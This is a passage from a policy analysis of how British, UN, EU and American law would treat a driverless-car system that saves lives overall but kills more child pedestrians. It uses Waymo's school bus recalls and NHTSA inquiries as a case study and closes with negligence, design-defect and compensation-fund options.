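If the problem emerged after authorisation, the regulator would have to rely on other powers. The department left software updates and learning from incidents out of the draft principles because it thinks conditions attached to each authorisation can cover them. The minister must also report every year on whether the fleet is achieving the Act's two aims. That report could be entirely favourable about System X unless the minister also followed principle 6 and counted children on foot.

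#### What the British public and industry said

In their earlier review, the Law Commissions, which advise on legal reform, set out three possible standards: as safe as a competent and careful driver, as safe as a driver who does not cause a fault accident, and safer overall than the average driver. Everyone who responded wanted automated vehicles to be safer than human drivers in general, but they disagreed about the rest. The second standard could be lenient towards System X. If a child runs into the road too late for a careful driver to stop, the car may not be at fault, however many such deaths occur across its fleet.

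In a later government consultation, 56% of respondents supported the careful and competent standard and 39% opposed it. Some opponents thought it was too low for machines that never get tired or drunk, while others doubted that the machines could meet it. The department chose this standard partly because manufacturers said nobody had defined a higher one, and partly to match the new international rules.

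The department also commissioned six public workshops, whose findings appear in *Public perceptions on the safety of automated vehicles* (2026). According to the consultation, participants moderately supported the standard, and supported it more once they understood that careful and competent drivers are better than average ones. They found the phrase "careful and competent" ambiguous and usually explained it by describing behaviour, not accident rates. Some suggested using the advanced driving test as a benchmark. The department's summary of the workshops covers the overall standard but does not report what participants thought about a system that was worse for one group. Better evidence on that question comes from an earlier call for evidence, in which respondents largely supported a principle of fairness between groups such as cyclists and pedestrians.

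### The United Nations and the European Union

On June 24, 2026, a UN forum on vehicle standards adopted the first global rules for fully driverless vehicles (Connected Automated Driving, *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles*, 2026). The two texts are UN Regulation No. 185 and Global Technical Regulation No. 26 (the law firm Bennett Jones, *First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles*). Both are meant to make these vehicles at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver.

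The rules' current status depends on the country. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) says they were expected to take effect about a month after adoption, whereas the British consultation, published a week before the vote, gives an expected date of early 2027. The two regulatory texts follow different legal procedures, which may explain the difference. Canada still has to write the framework into its own regulations.

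Manufacturers must show that a system poses no unreasonable risk. They do this with a safety case, a structured argument that sets out claims about the system and the evidence for each. They also need an audited safety management system and must monitor their vehicles after deployment. System X's total deaths would support a claim that it was safer than a careful driver. An assessor could still ask why 20 more child pedestrians would die and whether the manufacturer could prevent those deaths, and might find the risk unreasonable if the answer was poor. The assessment would therefore depend largely on whether assessors insisted on separate evidence about children.

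The European Union's regulation on automated driving, number 2022/1426, gives an indicative limit of one death per ten million hours of operation, counting all victims together. At Goodall's average car speed of 27.8 mph, that is one death per 278 million miles. Over the 91 billion miles in the running example, the limit would allow about 327 deaths, so both System X and System Y would exceed it. But a third system that killed 300 people would pass even if all of them were children on foot, more than seven times as many child pedestrians as human drivers kill. As with the tenfold rule, a strict limit on total deaths protects large groups much better than small ones.

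### Unreasonable risk in American law

American manufacturers certify their own vehicles instead of seeking federal approval, and NHTSA steps in mainly when it suspects a defect. The federal vehicle safety law of 1966 aims to protect the public from "unreasonable risk" of accidents caused by a vehicle's design, construction or performance, and of death or injury when accidents happen. A manufacturer that finds a safety defect must report it and fix it for free. If the manufacturer refuses, NHTSA can order a recall.

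The word "unreasonable" leaves room for judgement, since every car carries some risk, but the judgement is about a particular danger. A carmaker cannot keep faulty steering on the road by arguing that its brakes save more people than the steering kills. Drivers can have both good brakes and working steering, so there is no reason to accept the fault in exchange for the brakes.

Two rulings by the federal appeals court in Washington would affect how NHTSA could treat System X. In 1975, in a case about General Motors truck wheels, the court held that the government could prove a defect by showing a significant number of failures, without identifying the engineering cause. In 1977, in a case about steering parts in old Cadillacs, it held that the government did not have to wait for serious injuries before requiring a recall. NHTSA could therefore argue that System X was defective because it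 kept hitting children whom human drivers would have avoided, even if nobody knew why.

In practice, a regulator would need evidence more specific than the death rate. Even if children on foot died as often as in the running example, detecting a 50% rise in their deaths would take tens of billions of miles of driving, whereas a few videos can reveal that cars keep failing to slow down for children. A recall to fix that behaviour would leave the rest of System X unchanged, so it could preserve most of the 520 lives saved. The main weakness of this approach is that it could miss a danger with no recognisable pattern. If System X gave every pedestrian slightly too little room, for example, no single video might look alarming.

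### Waymo and the school buses

When a school bus stops for children, it displays red lights and extends a stop arm, and drivers must wait until it withdraws them. In autumn 2025, some of Waymo's cars stopped but drove on too early. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which Waymo filed, traces the error to a long-standing feature meant to keep the cars from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. After a release dated August 20 changed how the software predicted the movements of other road users, it sometimes wrongly determined that a waiting car was in the bus's way. The release improved one part of the software but unintentionally made the cars more dangerous around schoolchildren.

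Waymo traced the first known incident to September 22. In October its engineers noticed that the cars were passing buses more often and found the cause. NHTSA opened an investigation that month after video from Atlanta showed a car going around a bus as children got off. Waymo installed a fix in all the affected cars between November 5 and 17.

Austin's school district wanted Waymo to stop driving while children were travelling to and from school. On November 24 Tanya Topka, who runs NHTSA's defects office, sent the company an email, *School Bus Follow Up Austin* (2025), asking whether it had stopped, whether it had a suitable fix and whether it would file a recall. Waymo filed one on December 10, covering 3,067 vehicles. Every car had the new software by then, so the recall mainly put the defect and the remedy on record and gave NHTSA something to check the cars against.

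#### Counts that measure different things

Published counts of Waymo's school bus violations differ. Austin's school district documented 19 and public schools in Atlanta recorded six, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). The Austin district's police told Fox Business, for a report on the federal investigation, that they had cited the company 20 times. Waymo's recall report lists only the 12 citations that the company linked to the fault in the August software. None of the incidents in the recall report led to a collision.

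#### The argument from the overall record

Waymo refused to suspend service. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that the company believed the November update had made its cars better than human drivers around school buses. Before deciding on the recall, its safety board had looked at how often people illegally pass school buses. The recall report adds that the cars could still detect pedestrians and avoid collisions while passing a bus.

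These arguments are relevant, because many people also pass stopped school buses, and replacing Waymo's driving with human driving during a pause would have led to more injury crashes. Across all its cities, Waymo has had about 3.1 fewer injury crashes per million miles than its human benchmark predicts. If a pause had shifted 10,000 miles a day to human drivers for 175 school days, there would have been about five more injury crashes, most of them probably minor. That is a reason to prefer a quick fix to a long suspension, but it doesn't justify leaving the fault in place, because the cars could avoid other crashes without passing stopped school buses.

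Waymo's decision to file a recall is consistent with this, although no court had to rule on the argument as a result. The recall report has entries for the defect, the safety risk and the remedy, but none for the crashes that the rest of the software prevents. Two other recalls in 2026 also concerned particular situations. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) covers cars that might slow down but not stop for a flooded lane on a higher-speed road. The other recall covers cars that could enter a closed freeway construction zone and keep driving at speed. Waymo restricted freeway driving while it worked on fixing the second fault, much as a regulator might keep System X away from streets where children walk.

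#### After the fix

On January 12, 2026, a Waymo with nobody on board stopped in Austin for a school bus that was picking up children. The car sent a remote assistant in Michigan a query about whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant wrongly answered no, and the car drove past the extended stop arms, according to the NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). Five other vehicles also passed the bus. Two days later, a Waymo passed a bus on a special-needs route.

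The January 12 incident had a different immediate cause from the one in the recall report, but it posed the same danger to a child crossing the road. The NTSB is examining the behaviour itself, and by that measure the remote assistants are part of the problem. A company that checked only whether it had corrected the August software could miss this and call its fix a success. Human driving can also be a poor benchmark at a bus stop, because a car that merely matched the other five vehicles would still be breaking a law that protects children.

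On November 6, 2026, NHTSA opened a new inquiry into 2,895 Waymo vehicles to find out whether the software fix was adequate. The agency said that most of the incidents it had identified happened after November 17, 2025, when Waymo finished installing the software. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026). The inquiry could lead to another recall, but opening it does not mean NHTSA has found that the first recall failed.

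A majority of incidents after the fix does not show that the cars were passing buses as often as before, because the faulty software was in wide use for only about two months and the period since then is much longer. If there had been 20 incidents in those two months and 30 in the nine school months afterwards, 60 percent would have happened after the fix. Yet the monthly number would have fallen by two-thirds, from 10 to 3.3, and the rate per mile by even more because the fleet was growing. Even with that improvement, cars would have passed a school bus 30 times despite a signal meant to protect children. NHTSA has kept the total confidential, so outsiders cannot calculate the actual change.

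### Negligence and lives saved elsewhere

In negligence cases, courts also look at particular acts, asking whether a driver took reasonable care when someone was hurt. Koopman and Widen want to hold driving systems to the same standard and make the manufacturer answer for the software's mistakes. If a driverless car ran a red light and killed a child, the manufacturer could not defend itself by showing that its fleet had saved hundreds of other people. State traffic law works similarly. Since July 2026, California's police have been able to issue a notice to the manufacturer when a driverless car breaks a traffic law, whatever the fleet's overall record.

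This rule would help only some of the families whom System X harms. A family whose child ran out from behind a parked van might lose if no careful driver could have stopped in time. The fleet's record would be little help on its own, because courts usually require proof that the defendant's fault more probably than not caused the harm. If System X added 20 deaths to the 40 that human drivers would have caused, each of the 60 deaths has only a one in three chance of being an additional one. The chance would be higher if System X also prevented some of the 40 and caused others in their place, but the totals cannot show this. Negligence law could therefore leave every family without a remedy for a danger that clearly existed across the whole fleet.

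A claim that the design was defective might work better, and courts consider other people's safety when they decide such claims. Under the American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability* (1998), a guide that many American courts follow, the test is whether a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the danger. An alternative does not qualify if it would introduce other dangers that are equal or greater. The families would have a strong argument if slower driving near schools would save 20 children and cause five deaths in rear-end crashes, but the company would have a good defence if the only way to save those children were to redesign the braking so that 100 more car occupants died.

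So a company can get credit for lives its system saves, but only for those that would be lost if it corrected the fault. Most of the 520 lives saved by System X would not count, because making it drive more carefully near schools would hardly affect crashes on freeways.

The main objection to judging each act separately is that it may deter companies from offering a technology that saves lives, because they would pay for the people their cars kill and receive nothing from the people they save. This is partly wrong because avoided crashes don't lead to lawsuits. A safer fleet should therefore face fewer claims, as the insurance study of Waymo's cars found.

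But the same death may cost a large company far more than it costs a private driver. Suppose that half of all road deaths lead to a successful claim, and that a typical driver's insurance pays $100,000 per claim while a company pays $10 million. Insurers would pay $50 million for the 1,000 deaths under human drivers, and System X's manufacturer would pay $2.5 billion for the 500 deaths under System X, which is 50 times as much for half as many deaths. The figures are invented, but this kind of imbalance exists wherever drivers carry little insurance and have few assets.

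Excusing negligent driving because of a good overall record would be a poor solution. It would remove much of the company's financial reason to fix a fault, and it would leave victims and their families to bear the burden of the technology's success. The German commission suggested a middle course based on how airbags are treated. A death caused by an airbag that inflates wrongly is still a wrong, but the manufacturer is not liable if it did everything reasonably expected of it to prevent the death.

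American vaccine law is another model. After lawsuits drove several manufacturers out of the market, Congress created a fund in 1986 that pays people injured by childhood vaccines without requiring them to prove fault. A similar fund for driverless cars could pay the families of the children System X killed and limit the cost to its manufacturer. Lawsuits would then put less pressure on the company to correct the danger, so regulators would have to apply more.
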